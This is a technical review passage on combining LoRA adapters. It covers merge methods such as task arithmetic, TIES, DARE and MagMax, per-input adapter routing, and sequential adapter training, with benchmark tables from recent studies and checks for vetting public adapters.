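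Averaging the factors instead of adding them doesn't help. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) shows that when the adapters have weights λ and 1 − λ, their own products get weights of λ² and (1 − λ)². In an equal mix, each adapter acts at a quarter of its strength instead of the intended half, and both cross-terms also have a weight of a quarter.

According to *Decouple and Orthogonalize* (2025), merging the factors separately typically lowers average performance by more than 10% compared with merging the products. The advantage of merging the factors is that the result takes no more room than one adapter. *LoRA Merging with SVD* also produces a compact adapter, by adding the products and then keeping only the components with the largest singular values. A developer can also put B₁ and B₂ side by side and A₁ on top of A₂, which reproduces the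 sum of products exactly as one adapter of twice the rank. These size differences don't matter when a developer folds the update into the base weights, because the weight matrix stays the same size.

### Why the correct sum still interferes

Adding the products preserves each update exactly as trained, but not each adapter's effect on the output. In the small case, adapter 1 alone turns the input (1, 0) into (1, 0), while the merged pair turns it into (1, 1) because adapter 2 also acts on that input. Adapter 1 keeps its original effect only on inputs that A₂ maps to zero, such as (1, −1), and real activations rarely meet that condition.

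Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, list several ways in which a sum of products can go wrong:

- The two updates can point in partly opposite directions, so that adding them cancels some of what each one learned.
- They can point in nearly the same direction, so that the sum is about twice as strong as either. This can push a matrix past its critical strength even if each adapter alone stayed below it. With a threshold of 3, two aligned adapters of strength 2 are enough.
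- The two A matrices can respond to the same input directions, and then neither adapter can act without the other.
- One adapter can shift the activations that reach later layers, so that the other adapter receives unfamiliar inputs there. This can happen even when the two updates have no direction in common.

High-rank adapters seem to be harder to merge. In *Two-Stage Parameter Alignment for Multi-LoRA Merging in Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) report more severe conflicts between them. This makes sense because high-rank adapters use more directions and so have more chances to overlap.

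### Merge methods

Most merge methods alter the updates before adding them. Four are common in recent comparisons:

- Task arithmetic multiplies every update by the same number λ, such as 0.5, before adding.
- TIES removes the smallest entries of each update, picks the dominant sign for each weight, and averages only the entries that have that sign.
- DARE deletes a random share of each update's entries and scales up the rest to compensate.
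- MagMax keeps, for each weight, only the largest change that any adapter makes to it.

Suppose four adapters change one particular weight by +6, +3, −2 and +1 (in some tiny unit). The plain sum is +8. Task arithmetic with λ = 0.5 gives +4, and MagMax gives +6. If TIES has already removed the +1 as too small, it discards the −2 because its sign is in the minority and averages the other two, which gives +4.5. DARE's result depends on which entries it randomly deletes, but it averages +8 over many draws, the same as the plain sum.

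So three of the four methods weaken the combined update in this case, but on average DARE does not. This matters when comparing them, because a method can look better simply by making the update smaller.

### Four public adapters on one model

Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, tested these methods on adapters that others had published on the Hugging Face Hub, a public repository of models. They merged four LoRA adapters into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one each for mathematics, programming, general language tasks and medicine, by adding the four updates in one step with no further training. They then tested the merged model on GSM8K, HumanEval and MATH-500, a set of 500 harder maths problems.

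| Method | GSM8K | HumanEval | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, no adapters | 70.7% | 62.8% | 15.4% |
| Plain sum at full strength | 60.3% | 44.5% | 14.2% |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 0.5 | 70.5% | 56.1% | 17.0% |
| TIES | 71.2% | 54.3% | 17.2% |
| DARE | 62.2% | 45.7% | 14.4% |
| MagMax | 68.5% | 52.4% | 16.8% |

The standard errors are about 1.3 points for GSM8K, 3.9 for HumanEval and 1.6 for MATH-500. The plain sum clearly did damage. It scored 10 points lower on GSM8K and solved 30 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems. DARE did about the same damage, as expected from a method that leaves the average size of the update unchanged.

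Halving the updates restored GSM8K accuracy almost completely. HumanEval recovered only to 56.1%, 11 problems short of the base model. A gap of that size could be chance on such a small test, but TIES and MagMax fell short by more. Reducing λ further, to 0.3, raised HumanEval to 59.8% but lowered GSM8K to 67.5%, so no setting was best on both.

The plain sum did more damage with each adapter added. In a later run, Aharon and colleagues added the adapters one at a time, and GSM8K accuracy under the plain sum fell from 68.5% after the first to 65.1%, 62.9% and finally 61.5%. With task arithmetic it stayed between 68% and 71%. The plain sum also did worse when the model had ten attempts at each HumanEval problem. It solved 60.4% of the problems at least once, compared with 73.2% for the base model and 74.4% for the halved merge.

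Aharon and colleagues repeated part of the study on Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 with two adapters. The base model scored 49.8% on GSM8K. The merged models scored 49.2% with task arithmetic, 46.5% with TIES, 44.7% with the plain sum and 41.9% with DARE.

### What halving really restored

One objection to halving an update is that it also halves the adapter's benefit. A merge with λ = 0 would have had the best overall result on GSM8K (70.7%) and HumanEval (62.8%), even though it discards all four adapters.

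This would matter less if the four adapters had brought much to the model, but they hadn't. Aharon and colleagues also tested each adapter alone, which few merging studies do:

| Adapter alone | Test | Base model | With the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | MATH-500 | 15.4% | 16.4% |
| Mathematics | GSM8K | 70.7% | 66.0% |
| Programming | HumanEval | 62.8% | 59.8% |
| General language | TruthfulQA | 53.1% | 55.7% |
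| General language | GSM8K | 70.7% | 65.4% |
| Medicine | GSM8K | 70.7% | 72.3% |

The programming adapter did slightly worse than the base model at programming. The mathematics adapter's gain on its own test was within the noise, and no adapter clearly helped on GSM8K. Aharon and colleagues acknowledge this and say it partly explains why task arithmetic matched the base model so closely. Their experiment is good evidence that adding adapters at full strength can do harm, but it can't show whether a merge keeps the benefits of its adapters, because these adapters had almost none.

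The merge is also weak evidence of interference on GSM8K. On their own, the mathematics, general-language and medical adapters changed the score by −4.7, −5.3 and +1.6 points. The programming adapter lowered it by 2.2 in the later run, where it was added first. These changes total −10.6, and the merge lowered the score by 10.4. The agreement is partly luck, since each figure is uncertain by a couple of points, but the simplest reading is that the adapters' separate effects added up. The result may be different on HumanEval, where the programming adapter lowered the score by only 3 points and the merge lowered it by 18. Nobody ran the other three adapters alone on HumanEval, so we can't tell how much of the 18-point loss came from combining the adapters.

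The size of an update was a poor guide to how much it hurt performance. The mathematics update had a Frobenius norm of 16.6 over the whole model and the general-language update had a norm of 1.1, but they reduced GSM8K performance by about the same amount.

Aharon and colleagues also searched for a separate λ for each adapter and allowed negative values, which subtract an adapter. On 200 GSM8K training problems, the best value for the mathematics adapter was −0.5. With the chosen values, the merged model scored 67.2% on the full GSM8K test and 55.5% on the full HumanEval test, better than the plain sum but no better than halving every adapter. On the 200 training problems, −0.5 scored 5.5 points higher than leaving the mathematics adapter out, but each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the advantage may not be real.

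### Merges of adapters that do help

To measure what a merge keeps, one has to compare it with each adapter alone. Tang and colleagues define the share of the gain that survives as

retained gain = (merged score − base score) / (adapter's own score − base score)

A retained gain of 1 means that the merged model kept the adapter's whole benefit, and 0 means that it scores the same as the base model. On Mistral, the mathematics adapter alone raised GSM8K from 49.8% to 52.7%. The half-strength merge, the best in the study, scored 49.2%, so its retained gain was −0.6/2.9, or about −0.2. It had lost the only benefit that either adapter brought to that test. The original gain was small, so this single result is uncertain, but retained gain is the right measure.

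Many papers report the merged model's score divided by the adapter's own score, which is more flattering than the retained gain. *A Margin Perspective on LoRA* (2026) found that merge methods that need no further training were nearly tied on this ratio, at 92.9 to 93.3% when merging two adapters. If a base model scores 50, its adapter 70 and the merged model 65, the ratio is 93%, but the merged model retains only 75% of the adapter's gain over the base model.

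The losses can be far greater when there are many tasks. Li, Yang and colleagues trained one rank-8 adapter per task on two small models, then merged the adapters with fourteen methods. The table shows the average score for six language-understanding tasks from GLUE and for six reasoning tasks. The maximum score is 1, and an average can fall below zero because GLUE includes a correlation measure.

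| Method | GLUE, Llama-3.2-3B | GLUE, Qwen3-4B | Reasoning, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.016 | 0.339 | 0.772 |
| Task arithmetic | −0.083 | 0.087 | 0.776 |
| TIES | 0.047 | 0.154 | 0.779 |
| DARE | −0.085 | 0.083 | 0.781 |
| RegMean | 0.631 | 0.775 | 0.768 |
| READ | 0.823 | 0.838 | 0.770 |

The choice of merging method made almost no difference on the reasoning tasks, but on GLUE the four simplest methods destroyed the adapters' skills. Each GLUE adapter learns to answer with a few fixed labels, so the merged model may well mix up the labels, though the study did not test this explanation.

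The two methods that worked use more information than the adapters contain. RegMean chooses the merged weights by solving a least-squares problem for each neuron. READ, the method Li, Yang and colleagues propose, trains a small matrix that links each new adapter to the earlier ones, using data from all the tasks so far. A developer who still has the training data can therefore do much better than one who has only the adapter files.

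*Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering* (2026) adds the control that the halving experiment lacks. The study merged a domain adapter and a question-answering adapter for Portuguese reports on well drilling in nine different proportions, and also ran each adapter alone at the reduced weight it had in each merge. Without these single-adapter runs, the benefit of a weaker adapter is easy to mistake for a benefit of merging. In one comparison, the merged model fell further behind the question-answering adapter alone as the merging weight λ rose above 0.3, and at 0.9 it performed about as well as the base model. The effect varied between base models.

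### Checks before merging

Some public adapters should never be merged. Aharon and colleagues first picked two of these for their set. One, described on its page as a programming adapter, had an update so small (a norm of 0.02) that it barely changed the model's output. The other was listed for Llama-3.1 on its page, but its configuration file named Llama-3 as the base model. When these two replaced the programming and medical adapters in the checked set, the plain sum lost 21.7 points on GSM8K, compared with 9.2 without the swap in the same series of runs. Adding the near-empty adapter to the checked four changed the score by 0.3 points, so the adapter with the wrong base model accounts for essentially all of the extra loss.

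It is less certain that the mismatch was the reason. The adapter from the wrong base also had by far the largest norm, 46 against 16.6 for the next largest, and an update that size might have done as much harm on its own base, Llama-3. Running it there would settle the question. Either way, a developer needs to catch such an adapter, and a quick look at the output would have missed this one. On ten short prompts, its predictions differed less from the base model's than those of the sound mathematics adapter did.

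These checks would have caught both adapters, and the weak ones too:

1. Read the base model's name in the adapter's configuration file and compare it with the model in use, down to the minor version. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 count as different models, and so do Mistral v0.2 and v0.3. A repository page can be wrong.
2. Multiply out the update for every matrix, with the scaling constant from the configuration file, and compute the Frobenius norm over the whole model. Aharon and colleagues rejected anything below 1.0. That cut-off suits their 8-billion-weight model, where any value from 0.1 to 1.0 would have given the same verdicts, and other models may need another. The check catches empty adapters and says little about harmful ones.
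3. Run each adapter alone, on its own task and on every other test that the merged model has to pass. Leave out any adapter that doesn't beat the base model on its own task. This is the most laborious check and the one that would have changed the study most.
4. Run each remaining adapter alone again at the strength it will have in the merge.
5. Merge the products, and compare the merged model's answers with those of the same adapters running unmerged. Choose λ on problems that are not in the final test.

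Merging can change a model through rounding alone. Many developers store weights in a 16-bit format called bf16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bf16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so adding 0.00002 to a weight of 0.01 leaves it unchanged. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 trained adapters, and required 99% of answers to agree and the main results to differ by no more than two points. Only 3 of the 51 passed. Most differences were small, but one training method, whose updates were small and spread out, was weaker after merging.

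To find out how often public adapters fail the first two checks, Aharon and colleagues sampled 80 from the Hugging Face Hub, 40 for each of their two base models, Llama and Mistral. Six (7.5%) passed, all of them for Llama. Of the 62 that loaded, 41 were declared for a different base model and 11 had updates close to zero.

The 92.5% failure rate is the rate for someone who searches by model name and uses what comes up, not the share of public adapters that are broken. The sample came from keyword searches, so an adapter for Mistral v0.2 that turns up in a search for Mistral counts as a failure even if it works on v0.2. Three more samples of 40, for two smaller Llama models and Qwen2.5-7B, had pass rates between 7.5% and 12.5%. A sound adapter can still contain harmful behaviour, which neither check can detect.

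### Reusing public adapters for a new task

Merging can also be used to build a model for a new task out of adapters for old ones. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) tried this with 958 public adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 62 target tasks. For each task, they used 100 labelled examples to choose adapters and tune how strongly each one counted.

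| Method | Average accuracy over 62 tasks |
|---|---|
| Base model | 46.7% |
| Average of 30 random public adapters | 49.6% |
| 30 selected public adapters, tuned weights | 65.2% |
| New LoRA trained on the same 100 examples | 65.7% |
| New LoRA merged with public adapters, tuned weights | 67.5% |
| New LoRA merged with 30 adapters of random numbers | 67.2% |

Tuned merging was much better than the base model, but no better than training a new adapter on the same examples, which is simpler. Merging the new adapter with the public ones gained a little under 2 points. Liu and colleagues got almost the same gain when they replaced the public adapters with random numbers of similar size, so what the public adapters had learned contributed almost nothing. They suggest that the extra adapters mainly act as regularisation, which keeps the model from fitting the 100 examples too closely.

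Aharon and colleagues object that this pool was not properly checked, because the filter removed adapters with damaged or wrongly shaped weights but would have missed any trained on the wrong version of the base model. Some of the 958 may therefore have been useless. However, Liu and colleagues also ran the experiment with adapters they had trained themselves on the other target tasks. These helped more than the public ones, and the advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the adapters that did best on the new task. Relevance seems to matter at least as much as quality, and closely related adapters are easy to get in a laboratory but rare in a public collection.

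Combining adapters can fail to combine the facts they learned separately. In *Position*, a paper that calls for a pause in work on recycling LoRAs, Chen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained one adapter on invented facts about who is married to whom and another on where people live. They then asked where a given person's spouse lives. Averaging the two adapters, or choosing between them automatically for each token, produced correct answers less than 10% of the time on models with 3 to 70 billion weights.

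In their explanation, the first adapter learned to respond to a question about a person's spouse with the spouse's name, and the second learned to respond to a person's name and the word for residence with a city. A question about the spouse's home partly triggers both, so adding the adapters together pushes the model towards a mixture of two answers. Nothing makes the model use the first adapter's output as the second's input. Chen and colleagues prove this for a simplified one-layer model, and the experiments suggest that it holds in larger ones.

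Accuracy rose to between 73.5% and 95.1%, depending on the model, when both adapters were also trained on worked two-step answers about other, made-up people. It stayed below 12% when those answers left out the intermediate step. The worked answers could combine different relations. Accuracy was still 43% to 92% when one adapter saw answers about where a person's spouse studies and the other saw answers that combined a parent-child relation with a place of residence. Merging does not create the pattern of reasoning, so the adapters have to learn it in training.

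Combining adapters could make a good model worse at maths. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 68% of a set of hard word problems on its own. After Chen and colleagues combined two adapters trained on easier versions of the same problems, it solved 34% with averaging and 27% with automatic selection. They think the adapters, which were trained on solutions in plain language, suppressed the model's tendency to work problems out in code. The same team's later paper, *When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (2026), extends the tests to programming across languages and to history and geography questions, and again concludes that reuse works when the adapters' training sets share a template for solving problems.

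### Choosing adapters for each input

A merge applies one fixed mixture of adapters to every input. Interference appears much milder when the adapters are kept separate and a mixture is chosen for each input. Lee, Das and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA on the Go*, trained 260 adapters on different tasks for each of three base models. For each input, their system runs the model once with all 260 attached and measures how strongly each adapter responds in the last layer. It keeps the 20 strongest, gives them weights that add up to 1, and combines their outputs without changing the base weights.

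Lee and colleagues then looked for conflict among the chosen adapters and found that the two outputs pointed in partly opposite directions in about 16% of pairs. They concluded that destructive interference is not a dominant effect in their system, and its scores partly support this conclusion. On Llama-3.1-8B, the system beat both the base model and an equal mixture of the 20 adapters in all five groups of tests.

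This conflicts with the results from merging less than it appears to. Two outputs that agree in direction can still do harm by adding up to too strong a change, which the 16% figure doesn't measure. On the reasoning tests, the mixture of 20 adapters scored 38.3%, below the 43.3% of the strongest adapter alone. The adapters also came from one team and one training recipe, which avoids the defects that Aharon and colleagues found. Because the 20 weights add up to 1, each adapter acts at a twentieth of its strength on average, so this is a much milder test than applying four full-strength adapters to every input.

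In the same study, the base Llama model scored 3.8% on GSM8K. An adapter trained on GSM8K raised the score to 14.6%, while a medical adapter lowered it to 2.4%. Interference therefore seems to depend mostly on which adapters are active for an input and how strongly, and choosing adapters for each input controls both.

Per-input weights also help when a question needs two adapters at once. *qa-FLoRA* (Shukla, Sriram and colleagues, 2026) combines language adapters with adapters for maths, programming and medicine. At each layer, it measures how much each adapter changes the model's predictions for the question, and weights the adapters in proportion. On Llama-3-8B, it averaged 44.2% over nine combined tasks, against 38.5% for a fixed half-and-half mixture. Maths accounted for most of the difference (58.3% against 45.1%). On the medical tests, which had 150 questions each, the two methods scored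 within a point of each other.

Both methods take extra time, since each adapter has to process the input before the system can weigh that adapter. Lee and colleagues measured about 0.005 seconds per adapter, or 1.3 seconds for 260 adapters, before the first word of an answer. The adapters took up 6.8 gigabytes of memory, 22% as much as the base model.

### Switching between separate adapters

When each request belongs to one task, it is simplest to load only that task's adapter. The model then performs exactly as it did when the developer tested the adapter alone, and requests that match no task can go to the base model, which keeps all its abilities. Li, Yang and colleagues want a single combined model, but they agree that loading adapters separately is the right choice where each one has to stay intact. Separate adapters are also easier to maintain, because a new one needs its own tests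 but leaves the others unchanged. Adding an adapter to a merged model changes its behavior on every task, so all the tasks have to be tested again.

The system has to choose which adapter to load. Often the choice is already clear, because the user has pressed a button marked "translate" or the request comes from the billing department's software. Otherwise a small classifier can choose, but loading the wrong adapter hurts performance badly, as the medical adapter's score on GSM8K shows. Using the base model when the classifier's confidence is low limits the damage.

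Switching between adapters doesn't help when one answer needs two skills. The options then are to weight the adapters separately for each input, run a second pass with another adapter, or train one adapter on both skills together. Switching also requires software that can hold several adapters and attach the right one to each request. If the software accepts only a plain model, merging may be the only option. Adding each adapter at half strength is a reasonable starting point for merging a few that have each passed their tests alone, but the merged model has to be tested on each task to see whether the gains survive.

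## Training adapters one after another on the same model

Merging requires all the adapters to exist first. Tasks often arrive over months, though, and a developer may train each new adapter on a model that already carries the earlier ones. Researchers call this sequential or continual learning, but those terms cover three procedures that treat the base model and the earlier tasks differently. Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether LoRA handles a sequence of tasks better than full fine-tuning. All the results below are for LoRA.

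### Three procedures under one name

Suppose a developer has finished an adapter B₁A₁ for task 1 and now trains for task 2. Leaving out the scaling constant, the options are:

| Procedure | Matrix after task 2 | Base model | Task 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold each adapter into the weights and start a new one | (W + B₁A₁) + B₂A₂ | Overwritten, so the developer needs a saved copy to get it back | Its update stays, but the new one also acts on its inputs |
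| Carry one adapter through all tasks | W + B′A′ | Unchanged | Training overwrites its update |
| Freeze each old adapter and add a new one beside it | W + B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ | Unchanged | As with folding in, but the developer can still remove any adapter |

The first and third procedures give the same matrix, apart from rounding, so they should cause about the same amount of forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught Qwen3-4B twenty invented facts, one adapter per fact. Afterwards the model correctly answered 45.6% of questions that required using an earlier fact when they had merged the adapters into its weights, and 44.4% when they had kept the adapters side by side. The match is not exact, because the merged adapters covered more matrices.

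Training the same adapter on each task in turn is more restrictive than adding a new adapter for each task, because the single adapter's rank never grows. Suppose task 1 needs the update to turn the input (1, 0) into (1, 0), and task 2 needs it to turn (0, 1) into (0, 1). Two rank-1 adapters added together can do both, but a single rank-1 adapter can't learn task 2 without losing task 1, since all its outputs lie along one direction.

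Liu, Fang and He (2026), in *CoDe-LoRA*, list results for these procedures on T5, an older language model that writes its answers as text. The figures are average accuracy over all tasks at the end of the sequence:

| Method | 4 tasks | 15 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, task after task | 28.5% | 7.4% |
| One LoRA carried through | 43.7% | 1.4% |
| Old LoRAs frozen, new one added | 66.4% | 61.2% |
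| The same, with a penalty on overlap (O-LoRA) | 75.8% | 69.6% |
| One model trained on all tasks together | 80.0% | 76.5% |
| A separate LoRA per task, with the task known | 81.4% | 77.5% |

A single LoRA trained on 15 tasks in sequence retained almost nothing, probably because the model answered every question with labels from recent tasks. Freezing each adapter after training and adding a new one alongside it worked far better, but still ended 15 to 16 points below separately trained adapters.

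### Opposite verdicts from RoBERTa and BERT

Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks in turn, starting with sentence entailment (MNLI) and ending with fact checking. They merged each LoRA into the model before training the next. Before each test, they retrained that task's classification head, the small output layer that turns activations into labels. Performance on earlier tasks fell faster with LoRA than with full fine-tuning at every rank, and fell most at low ranks. Each LoRA task also left intruder dimensions (strong directions unlike any in the base matrix), which accumulated over the sequence. Full fine-tuning largely preserved the original structure.

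*Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* compares full fine-tuning with rank-8 LoRA on BERT. The model was trained on four GLUE tasks in sequence, with five seeds: entailment (RTE), paraphrase (MRPC), grammaticality (CoLA) and sentiment (SST-2). Accuracy on the first three tasks fell by an average of 19.9 points with full fine-tuning and 0.6 points with LoRA. But final accuracy over all four tasks was higher with full fine-tuning (64.5%) than with LoRA (59.5%).

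These figures are enough to work out how well the models knew each task just after training on it. Three of the four tasks had time to be forgotten, so the average accuracy at that moment is the final accuracy plus three quarters of the forgetting:

- full fine-tuning: 64.5 + 0.75 × 19.9 = 79.4%
- LoRA: 59.5 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 60.0%

Always giving the most common label would score about 53%, 68%, 69% and 51% on these four test sets, which also averages 60%. The LoRA models therefore seem to have learned almost nothing, which left them little to forget. Other results in the paper fit this reading. Freezing all of BERT's layers and training only the head gave 3.1 points of forgetting, about the same as the 2.6 for LoRA in that experiment. In a six-task run, MRPC accuracy fell by 36 to 37 points, close to the roughly 37 points a model would lose by switching from always answering "same meaning"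 to always answering "different meaning".

The learning rate is the likely cause. The BERT study used 0.00002 for both methods, which is normal for full fine-tuning but low for LoRA, and trained for three epochs on small datasets. Shuttleworth and colleagues used 0.00015 for rank 8 and trained for up to five epochs on larger datasets, of which MNLI alone has about 390,000 examples.

Results also depend on whether the heads are retrained. A test with a fresh head measures whether the model's activations still contain what the task needs, while a model tested with an old or shared head can also lose points because the head no longer fits. The BERT paper does not report whether its tasks shared a head, but the MRPC collapse suggests that they did, which could have inflated the 19.9 points for full fine-tuning. It also does not report whether each adapter was folded into the model or one adapter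 was carried from task to task. Folding in might have hurt LoRA in the RoBERTa study, but an adapter that learned so little would have looked harmless under any of the three procedures. Task order may matter as well, since RoBERTa began with its largest task and BERT with a very small one, but neither main comparison isolates its effect.

So the BERT result provides little evidence about how well LoRA retains what it has learned. The RoBERTa result is more informative, but Shuttleworth and colleagues kept α times the learning rate (αη) constant across ranks. Measured by αη/r, the rank-1 runs were therefore 64 times stronger than the rank-64 runs, so part of the heavy loss at low rank may come from strength rather than rank.

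### The same question on newer models

In recent work on larger models, LoRA does better than full fine-tuning, though neither does well. Laskar, Fu and TN (2026), in *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, trained Qwen3-8B on four customer-support tasks in a row: classifying a customer's intent, answering questions, summarising dialogues and deciding how to respond when tools are available. The first score below is exact accuracy, and the others measure word overlap with a reference answer.

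| Model | Intent | Questions | Summaries | Responses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 89.7 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 29.4 | 51.6 |
| Full fine-tuning in sequence | 25.9 | 21.0 | 48.4 | 42.4 | 34.4 |
| LoRA in sequence | 78.6 | 30.9 | 47.4 | 39.6 | 49.1 |
| One LoRA trained on all four together | 98.2 | 43.3 | 53.4 | 37.1 | 58.0 |

Here LoRA had learned the first task well, scoring 97.8 when trained on it alone, so its advantage over full fine-tuning is real. But after the whole sequence, the LoRA model was worse than the original base model at intent classification and slightly worse on average. LoRA did better in a second sequence, which trained Qwen3.5-9B on company call transcripts. It ended at an average of 64.6, compared with 48.9 before training and 69.8 for joint training.

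Reversing the training order shifted the damage to the task that now came first. With full fine-tuning, intent classification scored 98.9 when trained last, while the response task fell to 27.4. A developer can protect the most important task by training it last, but performance on the others will suffer. The methods section does not specify whether the LoRA runs trained a single adapter on every task or merged each new adapter into the base model before the next task, so these results can't establish which approach works better.

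### Damage to abilities nobody trained

Training adapters in sequence can also reduce the base model's general abilities, which most continual-learning studies don't measure. O'Neill and colleagues merged a rank-16 LoRA into Qwen3-4B after each of twenty facts, and along the way tested the model on 100 unrelated questions covering school maths, general knowledge and output format. Its score fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. The test is small, but the drop is about three times its standard error, even without accounting for the same questions being used each time.

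O'Neill and colleagues taught a model twenty facts one after another, training each fact either by repeating one statement or on 24 varied examples, such as rewordings, questions and consequences. After the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when trained on repeated statements and 46% when trained on varied examples.

In a second experiment, O'Neill and colleagues trained a model on one fact, then on ten more, using either varied examples or one repeated sentence at each stage. Varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the first fact by about 38 points, while varied examples for the first fact made no clear difference. They note that repeating one sentence also changes the weights more, so smaller updates may explain part of the gain.

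Much of what looked lost was still there in some form, and the new updates had mostly changed which fact the model recalled when asked a question. For facts that the model could no longer use at all, the original statement kept a median of 69% of the log-probability it had gained in training. Over two thirds of the wrong answers contained material from a more recently learned fact.

### A new adapter that may read but not write

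Li, Yang and colleagues offer a remedy for developers who must end up with one model. Their method, READ, starts from finished adapters and trains the links between them. For two adapters, the full set of possible links is

B₁G₁₁A₁ + B₂G₂₂A₂ + B₂G₂₁A₁ + B₁G₁₂A₂

where each G is a small r by r matrix. In the last two terms, one adapter's B acts on the other's A, which makes them trained versions of the cross-terms that cause trouble when a developer adds the factors before multiplying. READ allows B₂G₂₁A₁, in which the new adapter "reads" the input directions of the old one. It forbids B₁G₁₂A₂, in which the new adapter would "write" along the old one's output directions. The procedure for each addition is:

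1. Train the new adapter alone, at rank 8.
2. Rewrite its factors in a standard form. With the singular value decomposition BA = UΣVᵀ, the new factors are UΣ^½ and Σ^½Vᵀ. The update is exactly the same, but the factors no longer depend on accidents of the training run.
3. Freeze all the adapters and all the earlier links. Set the forbidden links to zero for good, the reading links to zero as a starting value, and the new adapter's own link G₂₂ to 0.3 times the identity matrix.
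4. Train only the new adapter's own link and its reading links, with one pass over the data of every task so far. For the sixth adapter on Llama-3.2-3B, that is 21,504 numbers.
5. Multiply everything out and add the result to the base weights. Keep the separate adapters and links for the next addition.

A new adapter that also reads through A₁ can leave the output on task 1 unchanged. For example, let B₁ = (1, 0), A₁ = (1, 0), B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (1, 1), and let (1, 0) be a typical input from task 1. The plain sum of the adapters returns (1, 1) for this input, because A₂ responds to it too. Setting G₂₂ = 1 and G₂₁ = −1 makes the new adapter respond to A₂ − A₁ = (0, 1) instead. Its output on the task 1 input is then zero, so the model returns (1, 0), as adapter 1 alone would. The input (0, 1) still gives (0, 1), as it does with the plain sum.

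The new adapter can learn this way of avoiding interference only if training includes examples from task 1. Banning it from writing along B₁ preserves only the old adapter's own term, because the layer still adds the new adapter's output on every input. This contradicts the argument by Li, Yang and colleagues that the ban preserves old skills by construction. For example, if G₂₁ stays at zero and G₂₂ is 1, the old input returns (1, 1) even though the new adapter never wrote along B₁.

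They compared READ with fourteen ways of combining the same adapters into one model. The table gives average scores, where 1 is the maximum, next to the best rival in each sequence of additions:

| Tests | Llama-3.2-3B: READ | Llama-3.2-3B: best rival | Qwen3-4B: READ | Qwen3-4B: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE, 6 tasks | 0.823 | 0.631 | 0.838 | 0.775 |
| SuperGLUE, 4 harder language tasks | 0.783 | 0.605 | 0.797 | 0.709 |
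| Specialist domains, 3 tasks | 0.887 | 0.846 | 0.852 | 0.794 |
| BBH, 6 reasoning tasks | 0.445 | 0.459 | 0.770 | 0.793 |

READ won 24 of 32 sequences. The eight it lost were all on the reasoning tasks, where one pass over the data often failed to teach the new skill. A single addition passed if it closed at least half of the gap on the new task and lowered scores on the old tasks by no more than 2 points on average and no more than 5 on any one of them. READ passed in 72 of 92 cases.

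The paper's own control experiment weakens the claim in its title, though. Six versions of the method, with different factor forms and rules about reading and writing, ended within 0.017 of one another. The standard form does make the outcome steadier. When the researchers re-factored the same adapters, scores shifted by 2.8 points without it and 0.7 with it. But the higher averages probably come mainly from training the links on data from every task. Most of the competing methods lacked that advantage, since they work from finished adapters with little or no training. The tests also include no more than six adapters, cover only tasks with fixed answers, and don't measure the base model's general abilities.

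### Keeping each update perpendicular to earlier ones

In the small case, READ ended with a new adapter that responds only to directions perpendicular to the old one's. O-LoRA (2023) pushes training toward this result from the start. It freezes the old adapters, trains a new one beside them, and adds a penalty that grows when the rows of the new A overlap with the rows of any earlier A. It needs no data from old tasks, but it can't be applied to an adapter that is already trained. On T5, the penalty raised final accuracy by 8 to 9 points over adding adapters without it.

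Perpendicular adapters can still interfere with each other on real inputs. If A₁ = (1, 0) and A₂ = (0, 1), a task 1 input such as (1, 0.5) still triggers the second adapter. Wang, Su and Ma (2026), in *Bilinear Optimization Divergence*, therefore make the new adapter perpendicular to the old tasks' activations instead of to the old adapters. They store activations from earlier tasks, find their main directions V, and require A₂V = 0, so B₂A₂V is also zero whatever B₂ learns. They remove any part of A₂ that lies along V before training and after every optimiser step, because Adam's rescaling can push A₂ back into those directions even when the gradient avoids them. Over four classification tasks on Qwen3-8B, this cut O-LoRA's forgetting from 2.20 to 0.43 points and raised average accuracy from 80.3% to 81.3%.

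The same trick fails for one adapter carried through all the tasks. If the factors start task 2 at A₀ and B₀ and change by ΔA and ΔB, the update changes by

B₀ΔA + ΔB A₀ + ΔB ΔA

Forcing ΔA to map the old activations to zero removes the first and third terms for those inputs, but ΔB A₀ remains, and A₀ was trained to respond to those inputs. Wang and colleagues remove this term by freezing B after the first task. The average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks shrank from 2.47 to 0.86 points, while average accuracy stayed nearly the same.

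Perpendicular updates have a drawback when tasks are related, because the new adapter can't reuse directions that would help it. Liu and colleagues calculated that the constraint removes the part of the unconstrained update that lies along earlier adapters' input directions. In their T5 runs, that part was about 5% of the update, and the penalty cut it to about 0.5%. Even so, accuracy on each new task before training on it was 49.5% without the penalty and 43.7% with it.

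In other cases there is little overlap to remove. O'Neill and colleagues added the O-LoRA penalty to their sequence of facts, which reduced the average overlap between adapters from 0.0076 to 0.0029, where 1 means identical input directions. Two random sets of 16 directions in a model of that width would overlap by about 0.006, so the adapters were already nearly unrelated without the penalty. Accuracy on earlier facts was 46.7% with the penalty and 44.4% without it, a difference too small to distinguish with three runs. The forgetting must have had another cause, such as the effect of each update on later layers.

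### When to keep adapters separate

When tasks arrive in sequence, the default should also be to train a separate adapter for each one on the untouched base model. To let a new task benefit from an old one, the developer can start the new adapter from a copy of the old adapter and keep both.

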